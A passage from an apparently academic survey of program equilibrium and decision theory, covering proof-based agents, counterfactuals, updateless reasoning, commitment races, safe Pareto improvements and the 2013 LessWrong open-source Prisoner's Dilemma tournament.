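The argument does not depend on the opponent's behaviour, since $q$ could be any statement. A proof that DIMCID defects shows that "DIMCID cooperates" is false, so the conditional holds whatever the opponent does. Against CooperateBot the outcome is (D,C), so a program designed to avoid being exploited exploits an opponent that always cooperates. Critch and colleagues had correctly applied Löb's theorem to DIMCID's matches against its own copy and against CUPOD, where both sides search for proofs, but missed that it also applies when the opponent does no reasoning.

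The published derivation by Duclaux and colleagues allows the same number of symbols for proving $p$ as for proving $p\vee q$, although the second proof is slightly longer. Halving the budget for the first proof, as Critch and colleagues do for CIMCIC, fixes this, and a machine-checked version in Lean confirms the theorem. As with CUPOD, the result requires a large budget, whose size depends on the opponent. Even with a budget of a trillion symbols, DIMCID cooperates with an opponent whose code is too long to describe in that many, because a proof is at least as long as the statement it proves.

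CIMCIC and DIMCID both rely on material conditionals, but only CIMCIC behaves as its designers intended. The next table shows why.

| Program | What it tries to prove | What it does if it succeeds | Is the "if" part then true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Agent` | If I take the \$10, I get less than for the \$5 | Takes the \$5 | No |
| Troll Bridge agent | If I cross, I get −10 | Wades | No |
| DIMCID | If I cooperate, my opponent defects | Defects | No |
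| CIMCIC | If I cooperate, my opponent cooperates | Cooperates | Yes |

A program may prove a material conditional of the form "if I take this action, this outcome follows." If the proof leads the program to take the action, the conditional is true only if the outcome does follow. If the proof leads the program to do something else, the conditional is true simply because its "if" part is false, so it gives no information about what the rejected action would have led to. A designer who has only material conditionals to work with should therefore use them as reasons for the action they mention, not as reasons against it.

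A program can also go wrong by cooperating. Swapping C and D in DIMCID's code produces a program that cooperates if it proves "if I defect, my opponent cooperates". The three steps above, with the same swap, show that this program cooperates with every opponent when its budget is large enough, so it gets −1 against DefectBot.

### Counterfactuals about impossible outputs

Such a rule of thumb doesn't tell a program how to compare all its options. To compare them, the program needs statements about what would happen if its code returned an output that it logically can't return. Demski and Garrabrant call these statements counterlogicals. Many philosophical accounts of counterfactuals consider the possible worlds most like ours in which the "if" part is true, but there is no possible world in which a correct calculation gives a different answer. Functional decision theory needs an account that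 handles such cases, because it varies the output of the agent's algorithm.

The main difficulty is deciding what else should change along with the program's output. Suppose a program evaluates defecting against an exact copy of itself. Both run the same calculation, so changing only one result seems arbitrary. If the opponent is only similar, Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the program's influence over it should fall sharply as the two become less alike, but they don't know how this would work. Some proposals rely on proof length, in the hope that spurious proofs will be longer than sensible ones, but spurious proofs can be short. Troll Bridge began as a counterexample to proposals of this kind.

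Correct counterfactuals look easy from outside. We can see that an agent that took the \$10 would get \$10, because we can imagine a different agent facing the same choice. Demski and Garrabrant observe that when we imagine this, we have already divided the world into an agent and a gap where the agent goes, and that making this division is most of the difficulty. An agent inside the world can't observe where the division lies.

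One way to separate sound counterfactuals from spurious ones is causal intervention, which sets the action by hand and leaves everything the action doesn't cause unchanged. *a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* proposes ignoring the difference between reliably making a choice and committing to it in advance. One respondent agrees that this works for the five-and-ten problem but says it amounts to intervening on the action. The respondent doubts it will work for other problems that proof-based decision theories were supposed to solve, such as the one in which an absent-minded driver can't tell which of two junctions he has reached. The same doubt applies to program games, because if the opponent has already read the code, intervening on the running program's action leaves the opponent's action unchanged, and the argument that defection dominates applies again.

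### Choosing a policy

Another approach is to evaluate whole policies, which specify a response to everything the agent might observe. Under updateless decision theory, the agent should follow the policy it would have committed to before it observed anything.

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the advantage with a card game. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low and may show it to Bob. Bob then announces his probability $p$ that the card is high, and Alice loses $p^2$ dollars. Bob's payoff rewards him for announcing what he believes.

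Suppose Alice draws a low card. If she shows it, $p$ is 0 and she loses nothing, whereas she would lose money by hiding it. But if she is the kind of player who shows low cards, Bob will know that any card she hides is high, and she will lose \$1 whenever she draws a high card.

| Alice's policy | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show low cards | \$0 | \$1 | \$0.50 |
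| Never show a card | \$0.25 | \$0.25 | \$0.25 |

Alice will show a low card if she decides after seeing it, but if she chooses a policy in advance, she will hide every card and halve her average loss. The same reasoning applies to program games because the opponent responds to everything the program would do, not only to the action it takes.

An agent can choose a policy in advance only if it can foresee every situation it might face. Demski and Garrabrant argue that an agent smaller than its world can't, because it will sometimes think of possibilities that its earlier self had never considered. Calculations make the problem worse. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes an agent that has already computed a bit that a powerful predictor doesn't yet know. If the bit is 1, the agent's reward depends on what the predictor expects it to do if the bit is 0. The agent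 would do best to choose its responses to both values as if it didn't know the bit. But nobody knows how to make an agent set aside the result of a calculation, because beliefs about mathematics don't start from a tidy list of possibilities that the agent could return to.

Selecting policies doesn't remove the original question either. A program that selects a policy while it runs will select only one, and it still has to evaluate what would have happened if it had selected another. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) continue work on this approach by studying several versions of updateless decision theory and sketching conditions under which agents that use them would keep their properties over time.

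### Learning what actions pay

An agent that faces similar decisions many times could learn what its actions earn instead of proving it. The first obstacle is that it never sees the results of actions it doesn't take. *Two Major Obstacles* shows this with a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a kind of betting market. A trader who starts with most of the money can bet that the agent will get very little if it takes the \$10. These bets are void unless the agent takes the \$10. The agent trusts the market price and takes the \$5, so the trader never loses any money and can make the same bets next time.

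Forced exploration breaks this pattern by making the agent try each action with a small probability ε. The agent then learns to take the \$10 nearly every time. Exploration plays the same role for learners as the chicken rule does for agents that rely on proofs. In a version of Troll Bridge for learners, the troll also blows up the bridge when the agent crosses in order to explore. A learner that can reason about proofs may then cross safely many times, find the Löbian proof one day, and never deliberately cross again.

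Exploration also gives misleading results when other players can predict the agent. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that explores applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. The interviewer may be unable to foresee a rare, random theft or may see no point in punishing it, so the agent learns that stealing is profitable. But if the agent stole routinely, the interviewer would see this in the code and wouldn't hire it.

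The Prisoner's Dilemma has the same problem. *Two Major Obstacles* describes an agent that plays repeatedly against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate it. Suppose the agent starts out cooperating but sometimes defects at random. The opponent can't predict these defections, so it still cooperates, and the agent gets a high payoff. The agent learns to defect, the opponent learns to expect this, and they end up defecting against each other. The agent correctly measured the payoff of an unpredictable defection, but it needed the payoff of being a program that defects, which is lower because the opponent learns to defect too.

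Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, avoid defining what reward an untaken action would have given. They motivate this with a problem in which option $a_0$ gives a reward of 1/2, and option $a_1$ gives 1 if the agent's program chooses $a_0$ and 0 otherwise. No agent could know all logical truths and always choose the better option here, because it would know which option it was going to choose, and the other option would always be worth more.

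Their agent faces a sequence of decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. Each time, it makes a choice and estimates its reward. It also considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. A rational agent in their sense satisfies two conditions:

- *It doesn't overestimate.* In the long run, its average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
- *It gives promising hypotheses a fair test.* If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must keep testing it by following its advice. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

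One hypothesis always recommends $a_0$ and predicts a reward of 1/2. Every test of it yields exactly 1/2, so its total shortfall stays at zero and the agent can't keep rejecting it. From some point on, the agent's own estimate must be at least 1/2. Since the agent doesn't overestimate, its average reward must also reach 1/2. Choosing $a_1$ always yields 0, so the agent has to choose $a_0$ on all but a vanishing fraction of occasions, and it never has to work out what $a_1$ would have yielded.

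The criterion handles the five-and-ten problem in the same way. With the payoffs divided by ten, one hypothesis recommends taking the \$10 and promises a payoff of 1. An agent that undervalued the \$10 would have to keep testing this hypothesis, and every test would yield the promised payoff, so the spurious low estimate couldn't persist.

Oesterheld and colleagues also show that agents with limited computing power can meet the criterion. When such agents repeatedly play a game against each other, they can converge to any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone, including mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. As with Tennenholtz's folk theorem, the result doesn't determine which outcome they will reach.

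The main weakness is that the guarantees hold only in the limit. An agent can satisfy the criterion and still take the \$5 a million times before it learns to choose better. The criterion doesn't constrain any single decision, so it can't guide a program that will play only once against an opponent that has already read its code.

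## Why thinking longer or seeing more can leave a player worse off

A program can judge all its options correctly and still earn less than a program that judges nothing. This happens when the opponent has read its code and knows how it will respond.

In an ordinary decision, free information can't lower the payoff a player expects, because the player can always ignore it. Let $e$ range over the things the player might learn. Then

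$$\sum_e P(e)\,\max_a EU(a\mid e)\ \ge\ \max_a EU(a).$$

On the left, the player sees $e$ and then picks the best action for it. On the right, the player picks one action without seeing $e$. That action is still available after every $e$, so looking first is at least as good. Free computation likewise leaves the player no worse off, because they can ignore the result.

The inequality uses the same probabilities on both sides, so it assumes that looking doesn't change what the player would see. Visible code breaks this assumption, because the opponent can see whether a program looks and act differently if it does.

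### Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. The row player's payoff comes first.

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Straight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each driver wants to do the opposite of what the other does. If player 2 decides by tossing a fair coin, player 1 averages 2 whether player 1 swerves or goes straight. If player 1 sees the result of the toss before choosing, player 1 gets 4 when player 2 swerves and 1 when player 2 goes straight, for an average of 2.5, a gain of 0.5.

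Now replace the coin with a designer who knows that player 1's program looks before it acts.

```python
def StraightBot(opp):
    return straight

def BestReply(opp):
    return straight if opp(BestReply) == swerve else swerve
```

A designer who expects to face BestReply should submit StraightBot, which earns 4, the highest payoff in the game. BestReply gets 1, the most it can get against StraightBot, since going straight would earn it 0. The two programs therefore form a program equilibrium. But StraightBot is safe to submit only because BestReply is known to choose the best reply to its opponent's program. If both players submitted StraightBot, they would crash and get 0 each. If player 1 were known to submit StraightBot instead of BestReply, player 2 would do best to swerve, and player 1 would get the 4.

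So far, the harm depends on what player 2's designer guesses about player 1. A program can also find out for itself whether its opponent gives way:

```python
def Bully(opp):
    return straight if opp(StraightBot) == swerve else swerve
```

Bully runs its opponent against StraightBot. If the opponent swerves in that test, Bully goes straight in the real game.

| | StraightBot | BestReply | Bully |
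|---|---|---|---|
| **StraightBot** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 | 4, 1 |
| **BestReply** | 1, 4 | never halts | 1, 4 |
| **Bully** | 1, 4 | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

StraightBot ignores its opponent's code and earns 4 against Bully, while BestReply predicts Bully perfectly and earns only 1. Two Bullies crash because each sees that the other would swerve against StraightBot, and so goes straight.

Suppose a designer thinks the opponent is Bully with probability $b$ and StraightBot otherwise, and considers only programs that don't randomise. A program that swerves for StraightBot gets at most 1 against either opponent. A program that goes straight gets 0 against StraightBot but can get 4 against Bully, so going straight is better when $4b>1$, or $b>1/4$. If both designers think Bully is that likely, both submit StraightBot, and the programs crash. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program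 Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes the same pattern in a game where two assistants schedule a meeting. Each designer chooses the best program given their beliefs, but the beliefs are wrong, and being able to read code doesn't prevent this.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) discusses a similar game by Vladimir Slepnev. A human and a program each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. The program can simulate the human completely, while the human knows only that the program is a very good predictor. The human writes 9, and the program foresees this and writes 1. Soares and Fallenstein find it uncomfortable that better prediction can hurt the player who has it. The human only had to predict that the program would respond to 9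 by writing 1.

### An agent that can predict its predictor

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor usually knows more than the agent. Gary Drescher suggested a version, now called "agent simulates predictor", in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor and can simulate it. The predictor can't simulate the agent, but it understands how the agent reasons.

The agent works out the predictor's forecast and learns whether the opaque box contains the million. Either way, taking both boxes adds \$1,000, so it takes both. The predictor can follow this argument without running anything, so it leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets \$1,000. An agent that couldn't work out the forecast might have expected the forecast to match its choice, taken one box, and received \$1,000,000.

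The post *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* works through two formal versions of Newcomb's problem. In both, the predictor fills the opaque box only if it finds a proof that the agent will take one box. The agent looks for a proof that some action pays \$1,001,000, then \$1,000,000, then \$1,000, and takes the first action for which it finds one. One player uses the axioms of Peano Arithmetic (PA), and the other uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which can prove that PA is sound.

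| Predictor searches | Agent searches | Agent takes | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| all proofs in PA | ZFC proofs up to a fixed length | one box | \$1,000,000 |
| ZFC proofs up to a fixed length | all proofs in PA | both boxes | \$1,000 |

When the agent uses ZFC, it can prove that the predictor's logic, PA, is sound. It has a short proof that it takes one box if and only if PA proves that it does. The predictor fills the box under the same condition, so the agent can prove that taking one box pays \$1,000,000. It finds no proof of a higher payoff, so it takes one box.

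When the agent uses PA, it can retrace the predictor's whole search, because that search is finite, and so prove whether the box is full. The best payoff it can prove comes from taking both boxes, which pays \$1,001,000 if the box is full and \$1,000 if it is empty, so it takes both in either case. ZFC has a short proof that the agent takes both, so the predictor finds it and leaves the box empty.

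A commenter on the post notes that PA can't prove that ZFC is consistent, so the second agent has no reason to trust its predictor, and taking both boxes may even be right. The commenter still finds it worrying that this agent proves "if I take one box, I get \$0" and doesn't prove "if I take one box, I get \$1,000,000". More computing power causes the loss only if the agent also treats the forecast as settled after computing it, even though the predictor derived that forecast from the agent's own reasoning.

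### Who acts first

*In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (Demski, 2018) suggests an informal way to order events in such cases. A calculation comes later in "logical time" than whatever its result depends on. Suppose a chess player imagines moving a bishop, loses the imagined game, and plays something else. The real move depends on how the imagined game went, so it comes later in logical time.

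Newcomb's predictor acts before the agent in clock time, but if the forecast depends on the outcome of the agent's reasoning, that reasoning comes first in logical time. In Chicken, the two programs are submitted at the same time, but StraightBot acts first in logical time because BestReply's action depends on StraightBot's, while StraightBot's depends on nothing. Predicting a player means acting after them, which is a disadvantage in Chicken. In a Nash equilibrium, each player responds to the other, so each acts after the other. Two copies of BestReply can't reach this by simulation, because each must simulate the other and neither finishes.

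Demski also sketches a version based on proofs, in which a fact comes later if its shortest proof is longer. This explains why the second agent in the table goes wrong. It can search through longer proofs than its predictor, but the predictor has stronger axioms and reaches some of the same conclusions in fewer steps. In the agent's weaker system, the forecast comes early and the agent can't influence it. But an outside observer can see that agents who act as if they controlled the forecast end up richer.

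Demski asks readers not to take the idea too seriously. The idea includes no rule for deciding which program is first when two reason about each other, and those cases are the hardest.

### Commitment races

If acting first is an advantage, players have a reason to hurry. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options arose, for example whether somebody created those options as part of a threat. He calls these agents consequentialists, in a narrower sense than usual. He describes them as bullies, because they threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and also as cowards, because they give in to credible threats. The program Bully above does both.

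Such agents learn about each other over time, and each adapts to the commitments it has already learned about. An agent therefore gains by committing before it learns what others have done, and early enough for them to learn about its commitment. But an agent that commits early has had less time to think. All the agents would benefit if everyone thought longer before committing, yet each would benefit from committing slightly sooner than the rest. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players pass a growing pot of money back and forth and each is tempted to take it one turn early.

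In his example of a disaster, two well-intentioned artificial agents each think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to resist and punish bullying. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its threshold. They meet years later and become locked in a war.

Two reasonable standards of fairness can conflict. In one example, two players divide \$10 and get nothing if they fail to agree, and player 2 has no use for more than \$6. The Nash solution maximises the product of the players' gains, which gives them \$5 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each player the same fraction of the most they could get, here \$10 and \$6, so player 1 gets \$6.25 and player 2 gets \$3.75. If player 1 has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and player 2 to the Nash solution, their demands total \$11.25,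 and each sees the other as trying to force an unfair split.

Kokotajlo argues that even agents clever enough to make such commitments are under pressure to commit early, before they have had time to see the danger. Another objection is that threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people. He replies that an artificial agent can bind itself by altering its code, which people can't do, and may have less reason to worry about its reputation. He calls his claims "vaguely stated and weakly held", and supports them with examples rather than a model. How serious the problem is depends on how many agents are consequentialists in his sense and how well they can see each other.

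### Refusing to reward threats

Soares and Fallenstein describe a blackmailer who can predict an agent from its source code. The blackmailer has a computer virus that would cost both sides at least \$150 million, and the agent can stop it by paying \$100 million. The blackmailer releases the virus only when confident that the agent will pay.

Once the virus is out, paying costs less than refusing. An agent that follows causal decision theory would therefore pay, and the blackmailer foresees this, so the threat succeeds. An updateless agent compares policies instead. It loses \$100 million if its policy is to pay and nothing if its policy is to refuse, because the blackmailer never releases the virus against an agent that will refuse.

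Refusing to pay completely protects the agent from a blackmailer who predicts correctly and threatens only when a threat would be profitable. Other blackmailers may release the virus regardless of what they predict. If this happens with probability $f$, an agent known to refuse loses about $150f$ million on average, while an agent known to pay loses 100 million every time. Refusing is better as long as $f$ is below two thirds.

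Choosing a policy isn't enough if the blackmailer copied the agent's code earlier. Suppose the agent can rewrite itself after the copying but before the blackmailer decides whether to threaten it. A causal reasoner sees that rewriting itself can't change the old copy, so it expects to face the threat anyway and would rather be free to pay. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it might give up \$49 million to avoid becoming an agent that refuses. As a remedy, they favour having the agent treat its decision as fixing the output of its algorithm wherever that algorithm runs, including in the blackmailer's prediction. Nobody has yet managed to define the counterfactuals about impossible outputs that this requires.

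A player can also refuse to give way only some of the time. In Chicken, a program could swerve against opponents who swerve, and swerve against StraightBot with a probability just below 3/4. StraightBot then averages slightly less than $4\times 3/4=3$, the payoff when both players swerve, so a designer who expects to face this program does better by swerving. If the program still faces StraightBot, it loses little, averaging just under 0.75 compared with 1 for always swerving.

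DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, discusses a general form of this idea, in which a player demands a fair share and rejects unfair demands in proportion to how unfair they are. This policy works if the other side chooses its demand in response to it. But a player who adopts the policy deliberately ignores the other side's demand when choosing it, for fear of exploitation. DiGiovanni asks why the other side shouldn't do the same.

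### Conditional commitments

A commitment can be conditional, unlike StraightBot's. The Chicken version of CliqueBot swerves if the opponent's text is identical to its own and otherwise goes straight. Two copies get 3 each, and a designer who submits any other program against it gets at most 1.

DiGiovanni accepts that commitments of this kind solve the Prisoner's Dilemma, at least when both players want mutual cooperation and only need a way to reach it. In Chicken, the players prefer different outcomes. If each designer writes a conditional program that favours their own side, both programs go straight, so the equilibrium selection problem remains.

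*Open-minded updatelessness* deals with a different weakness of early commitments, the lack of foresight that Demski and Garrabrant point out. An open-minded agent does what a wiser version of its earlier self would have committed to. It may take new ideas into account, but it ignores information that would weaken its bargaining position.

An agent that can follow this rule and convince others that it does need not suffer for a commitment it made simply out of ignorance. Suppose the two agents in Kokotajlo's war clashed only because neither had heard of the other's bargaining solution. Each could now consider what it would have chosen had it known about the other's solution.

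The rule doesn't stop them from making incompatible demands on purpose. DiGiovanni observes that when two updateless agents both refuse to consider each other's demands, they are back in a simultaneous game of Chicken. With the payoffs used here, going straight has the higher expected payoff for a player who thinks the other is more than 50% likely to swerve. If each thinks the other is 60% likely to swerve, each expects 2.4 from going straight and 2.2 from swerving, so both go straight and get 0. Each has used its information correctly, but their expectations can't both be right.

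### Renegotiation

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a way to make clashes less harmful without first settling who should win. A *Pareto improvement* leaves no player worse off and at least one better off. A *safe Pareto improvement* changes the instructions that players give their representatives so that every player is sure to do at least as well as they would have otherwise. DiGiovanni and colleagues give the example of two parties heading for war over a piece of land. The parties could tell their representatives to hold a lottery instead, in which each side's chance of getting the land equals its chance of winning the war. Neither party needs to know how the representatives would have behaved, but both have to accept the same replacement.

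DiGiovanni and colleagues build such improvements into programs that can renegotiate. Each program contains an ordinary program as its default, and proceeds as follows.

1. If the opponent is not a renegotiating program, play the default.
2. Otherwise, work out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. If both programs propose the same Pareto improvement on that outcome, play it.
4. If they don't, play the default outcome.

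If both designers use StraightBot as their default, and both programs propose to replace a crash with mutual swerving, each designer gets 3 instead of 0. Adding renegotiation to a program never leaves its designer worse off, whether or not the opponent agrees to a change, as long as opponents who don't agree treat the new program just as they would have treated its default.

The players still have to propose the same improvement. If one proposes replacing the crash with (4,1) and the other with (1,4), they still crash. DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution in which each program announces a set of outcomes it would accept. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an outcome from the overlap such that no other outcome in the overlap is better for both players.

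They prove that, under similar assumptions, a designer never loses by accepting outcomes down to a certain floor. A player's floor is their lowest payoff in any efficient outcome, meaning one with no Pareto improvement. In Chicken, the efficient outcomes are (3,3), (4,1) and (1,4), so each driver's floor is 1, the payoff for giving way to a driver who goes straight. Two drivers who would have crashed are therefore each sure of at least that payoff.

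Designers can accept the floor and still hope for more. Each program reads the other's before announcing its set, so it can add the low outcomes only against opponents that would otherwise leave it worse off. The added outcomes give the opponent no more than its own floor or what it was already getting, whichever is higher. If player 1 offered more, for example by accepting (3,3), player 2 would have a reason to remove (4,1) from its own set. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that programs cannot, in general, guarantee anything above the floor, even if they renegotiate repeatedly.

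The theorem assumes that programs can read each other exactly and recognise a renegotiating program. It also assumes that designers choose the wider set when they expect it to make no difference to their payoff, and that opponents won't take advantage of the wider set. The last assumption matters a lot in Chicken. Suppose both players know that any crash will become an outcome worth 1 to each. Going straight now gives 4 or 1, and swerving gives 3 or 1, so going straight is no longer risky. If both players therefore make StraightBot their default, they get 1 each. They would have averaged 2 if each had tossed a coin in the original game. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it compares a designer's programs while holding beliefs about the opponent fixed. The improvement is safe relative to the defaults, but the prospect of renegotiating may change which defaults people choose.

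### Why capable players may still fight

DiGiovanni raises the same difficulty for a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which two players who disagree about what is fair make a series of offers. Each new offer is worse for the player who makes it and slightly worse for the other player too, as in (100,100), (98,99), (96,98). The offers eventually meet at a deal that is slightly wasteful but better than a fight, and neither player gains by starting with a greedier idea of fairness.

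This procedure works if both players take part, but one may prefer not to. For example, player 1 may be confident that player 2 will back down without it. If player 1 joined, player 2 would know that the worst conflict couldn't happen and might demand more. Player 2 could promise not to demand more, but would have to prove what it would have demanded if player 1 had stayed out.

DiGiovanni uses cases like this to argue against the view that sufficiently intelligent agents would always avoid a fight because some deal would leave both better off. Both may know that such deals exist and still disagree about which one to make. Each may also judge a tough demand to be worth the risk, even if both later regret the result. They may also have private information that they can't prove to each other, such as how likely each is to win.

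DiGiovanni doubts that greater intelligence would solve the problem by leading all agents to bargain in the same way. Two agents with the same decision theory can still differ in their starting beliefs, how they model the situation, and which facts about the opponent they notice. The best way to bargain also depends on the opponent, so agents that have met different opponents may learn different methods. And an agent may become powerful enough for a high-stakes dispute before it is good at bargaining.

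A post from April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argued that an agent can avoid the problem by committing before it simulates the other side. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The author now claims only that the method might prevent a disaster when the two sides' demands are already nearly compatible.

DiGiovanni expects capable agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict. Fair demands are less risky than aggressive ones because a wider range of opponents will accept them. But he objects to treating this outcome as certain, since an agent with unusual values or beliefs may still think an aggressive demand is worth the risk.

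## Partly visible code, tournaments and populations of programs

So far, every program could read all of its opponent's source code, but Duclaux and colleagues also study programs with less information. In their version of the program game, each program receives a signal instead of its opponent's source code. The signal assigns a probability to each program that the opponent might have submitted, and the rules fix which signal each program produces. If every signal identifies its program with certainty, the game is Tennenholtz's. If all programs produce the same signal, no program can respond to anything about its opponent, so choosing a program amounts to choosing an action.

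### Changes that the other player can't detect

Suppose a program learns only how its opponent acts against CooperateBot and DefectBot. Call a program fair if it cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot. One fair program cooperates with all fair opponents, so two copies of it get 2 each. Another program defects against all fair opponents but otherwise acts the same way. It passes the same two tests, so a designer who switches to it keeps the opponent's cooperation and gets 3. Duclaux and colleagues point out that tests can deter defection only if a program can't distinguish its real opponent from a test.

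A player has *undetectable deviations* if, for any program the player might submit, any signal that program might receive, and any action, there is another program that looks the same to the opponent and takes that action on that signal. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the program game's pure equilibria (those in which neither designer randomises) have exactly the same outcomes as the base game's pure Nash equilibria. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

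If player 1's action in an equilibrium of the program game weren't a best response to player 2's action, player 1 could submit a lookalike program that takes a better action on the same signal. Player 2's program couldn't detect the change, so it would act as before and player 1 would gain. That contradicts the definition of equilibrium, in which no player can gain by switching programs. The same argument applies to player 2, so the two actions form a Nash equilibrium of the base game. Conversely, every pure Nash equilibrium of the base game remains an equilibrium when players submit constant programs, whatever the signals are.

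The proof treats the players one at a time, so hiding just one player's deviations is enough to prevent cooperation in a pure equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma. If only player 1 can deviate undetected, player 1 must defect, and player 2 then does best by defecting too.

The condition limits how informative the signals can be. Each group of lookalikes must contain at least one program for every action, so with eight programs and two actions, the signals can sort the programs into at most four groups. More informative signals break the condition but don't guarantee cooperation. The theorem identifies cases in which visibility is useless, but it doesn't determine how much visibility would be enough for cooperation.

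### Translucent players and similar programs

Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass had already studied *translucent* players, who believe that if they change their plans, the other players might find out and act differently. (The philosopher David Gauthier used the same word for people whose intentions are partly visible.) Valerio Capraro and Halpern used the idea to explain why people cooperate in social dilemmas.

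A simple version shows how much leakage is enough. Suppose player 1 thinks that player 2 plans to cooperate with probability $\beta$. If player 1 switches to defecting, player 2 learns of it with probability $\alpha$ and defects too. Cooperating is then worth $3\beta-1$ to player 1, and defecting is worth $3\beta(1-\alpha)$, so cooperating is at least as good when

$$\alpha\beta \ge \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

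If player 1 is certain that player 2 plans to cooperate ($\beta = 1$), a one-in-three chance of a leak ($\alpha = 1/3$) is enough to justify cooperating. If $\beta$ is one half, $\alpha$ must be at least two thirds. If $\beta$ is below one third, even a certain leak isn't enough. When $\alpha$ is 0, defecting is always better, as in the ordinary game.

This calculation assumes that player 2 would respond to a leak by defecting. In a program game, the opponent's code specifies the response, so a designer doesn't have to assume it.

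*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023), by Caspar Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein and three co-authors, reduces the information each program receives about the other to a single number. According to Duclaux and colleagues, this number measures how similar the two programs are, and each program chooses its probability of cooperating based on it.

If the measured difference is zero only for identical texts, a program that cooperates at zero and otherwise defects is CliqueBot. A looser measure would let more programs cooperate. But if it also gave a difference of zero between the cooperative program and one that defects, a designer could submit the defecting program and get 3. A useful measure therefore has to count the changes that affect a program's action and ignore the rest.

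### The 2013 tournament

In 2013, Alex Mennen ran a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament on the web forum LessWrong, with a prize of half a bitcoin, in which programs could read each other's code. Each entry was a function in the programming language Scheme. It played once against every other entry and had ten seconds to return C (cooperate) or D (defect). A program that ran out of time got the payoff for cooperating, while its opponent got the payoff for facing a defector. Mennen intended this rule to remove any reason to stall or to make an opponent stall.

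Of the 21 entries, Margaret Sy's won with 39 points, ahead of programs with 38 and 36. All three ignored their opponent's code and chose at random. Sy's program defected about 80% of the time, and the other two defected half the time.

This is weak evidence that reading code is useless, because luck strongly affected the scores. Three entries always cooperated, but they scored 24, 26 and 28 because some of their opponents acted randomly. When a reader ran the tournament another hundred times, Sy's program came third, averaging about 35 points, and a program by an entrant called Quinn came first, averaging about 37.

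In the original tournament, Quinn's program cooperated only with the three unconditional cooperators. Against everyone else, it waited nine seconds and then defected. An opponent that simulated this wait more than once would run out of time and get 0 points instead of the 1 point from mutual defection. Quinn's program got 1 point either way, but lowering a rival's score helped because only first place won the prize. Under Mennen's rule, a designer who cared only about points no longer had a reason to stall, but one who wanted to finish ahead of the others still did.

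How well a program did also depended on the other entries. Some participants had written elaborate programs to deal with equally elaborate opponents, but many entries were simple. Several commenters suggested running the tournament over multiple generations, so that programs would have to do well against other successful programs.

### Eight programs in a population

Duclaux and colleagues study such a process with eight programs, some of which come from the 2013 tournament. Four are CooperateBot, DefectBot, DUPOC and CUPOD. The other four decide by running their opponent against other programs.

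| Program | Rule |
|---|---|
| TitForTatBot | Do what the opponent does against CooperateBot |
| DBot | Do the opposite of what the opponent does against DefectBot |
| OBot | Cooperate only if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| EBot | Defect if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot; otherwise cooperate if it cooperates with CooperateBot or CopyBot |

DBot is the same as ReverseTrollBot. TitForTatBot uses a simulation instead of earlier rounds. The payoffs are the ones used here, and the proof budgets are large.

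With full visibility, and designers who may randomise among these eight programs, the equilibria fall into three groups.

| Group | Examples of the mix each designer uses | Probability that both cooperate | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | DUPOC alone; or 2/3 CooperateBot and 1/3 DUPOC | 1 | 2 |
| Partial cooperation | 1/2 CooperateBot, 1/3 OBot and 1/6 EBot | 11/18 | 1.5 |
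| Full defection | DefectBot alone; or 2/3 DefectBot and 1/3 OBot | 0 | 0 |

In the partly cooperative equilibrium, EBot exploits CooperateBot and OBot exploits EBot, while CooperateBot and OBot cooperate with each other. At the given proportions, all three earn the same average payoff, and none of the other five programs earns more.

DUPOC is the only program that both designers must use in every fully cooperative equilibrium, always with a probability of at least 1/9. The only other programs that can appear in these equilibria are CooperateBot and TitForTatBot. Let their probabilities be $c$ and $t$. DefectBot earns 3 against CooperateBot and 0 against the other two, so it averages $3c$. OBot earns 2 against CooperateBot, 3 against TitForTatBot and 0 against DUPOC, so it averages $2c+3t$. Neither average can exceed 2, the payoff from full cooperation, which gives

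$$3c\le 2,\qquad 2c+3t\le 2.$$

Adding one ninth of the first inequality to one third of the second gives $c+t\le 8/9$, which leaves at least 1/9 for DUPOC. Programs that cooperate too readily can therefore be part of an equilibrium, but only if there are enough DUPOCs to make exploiting those programs unprofitable.

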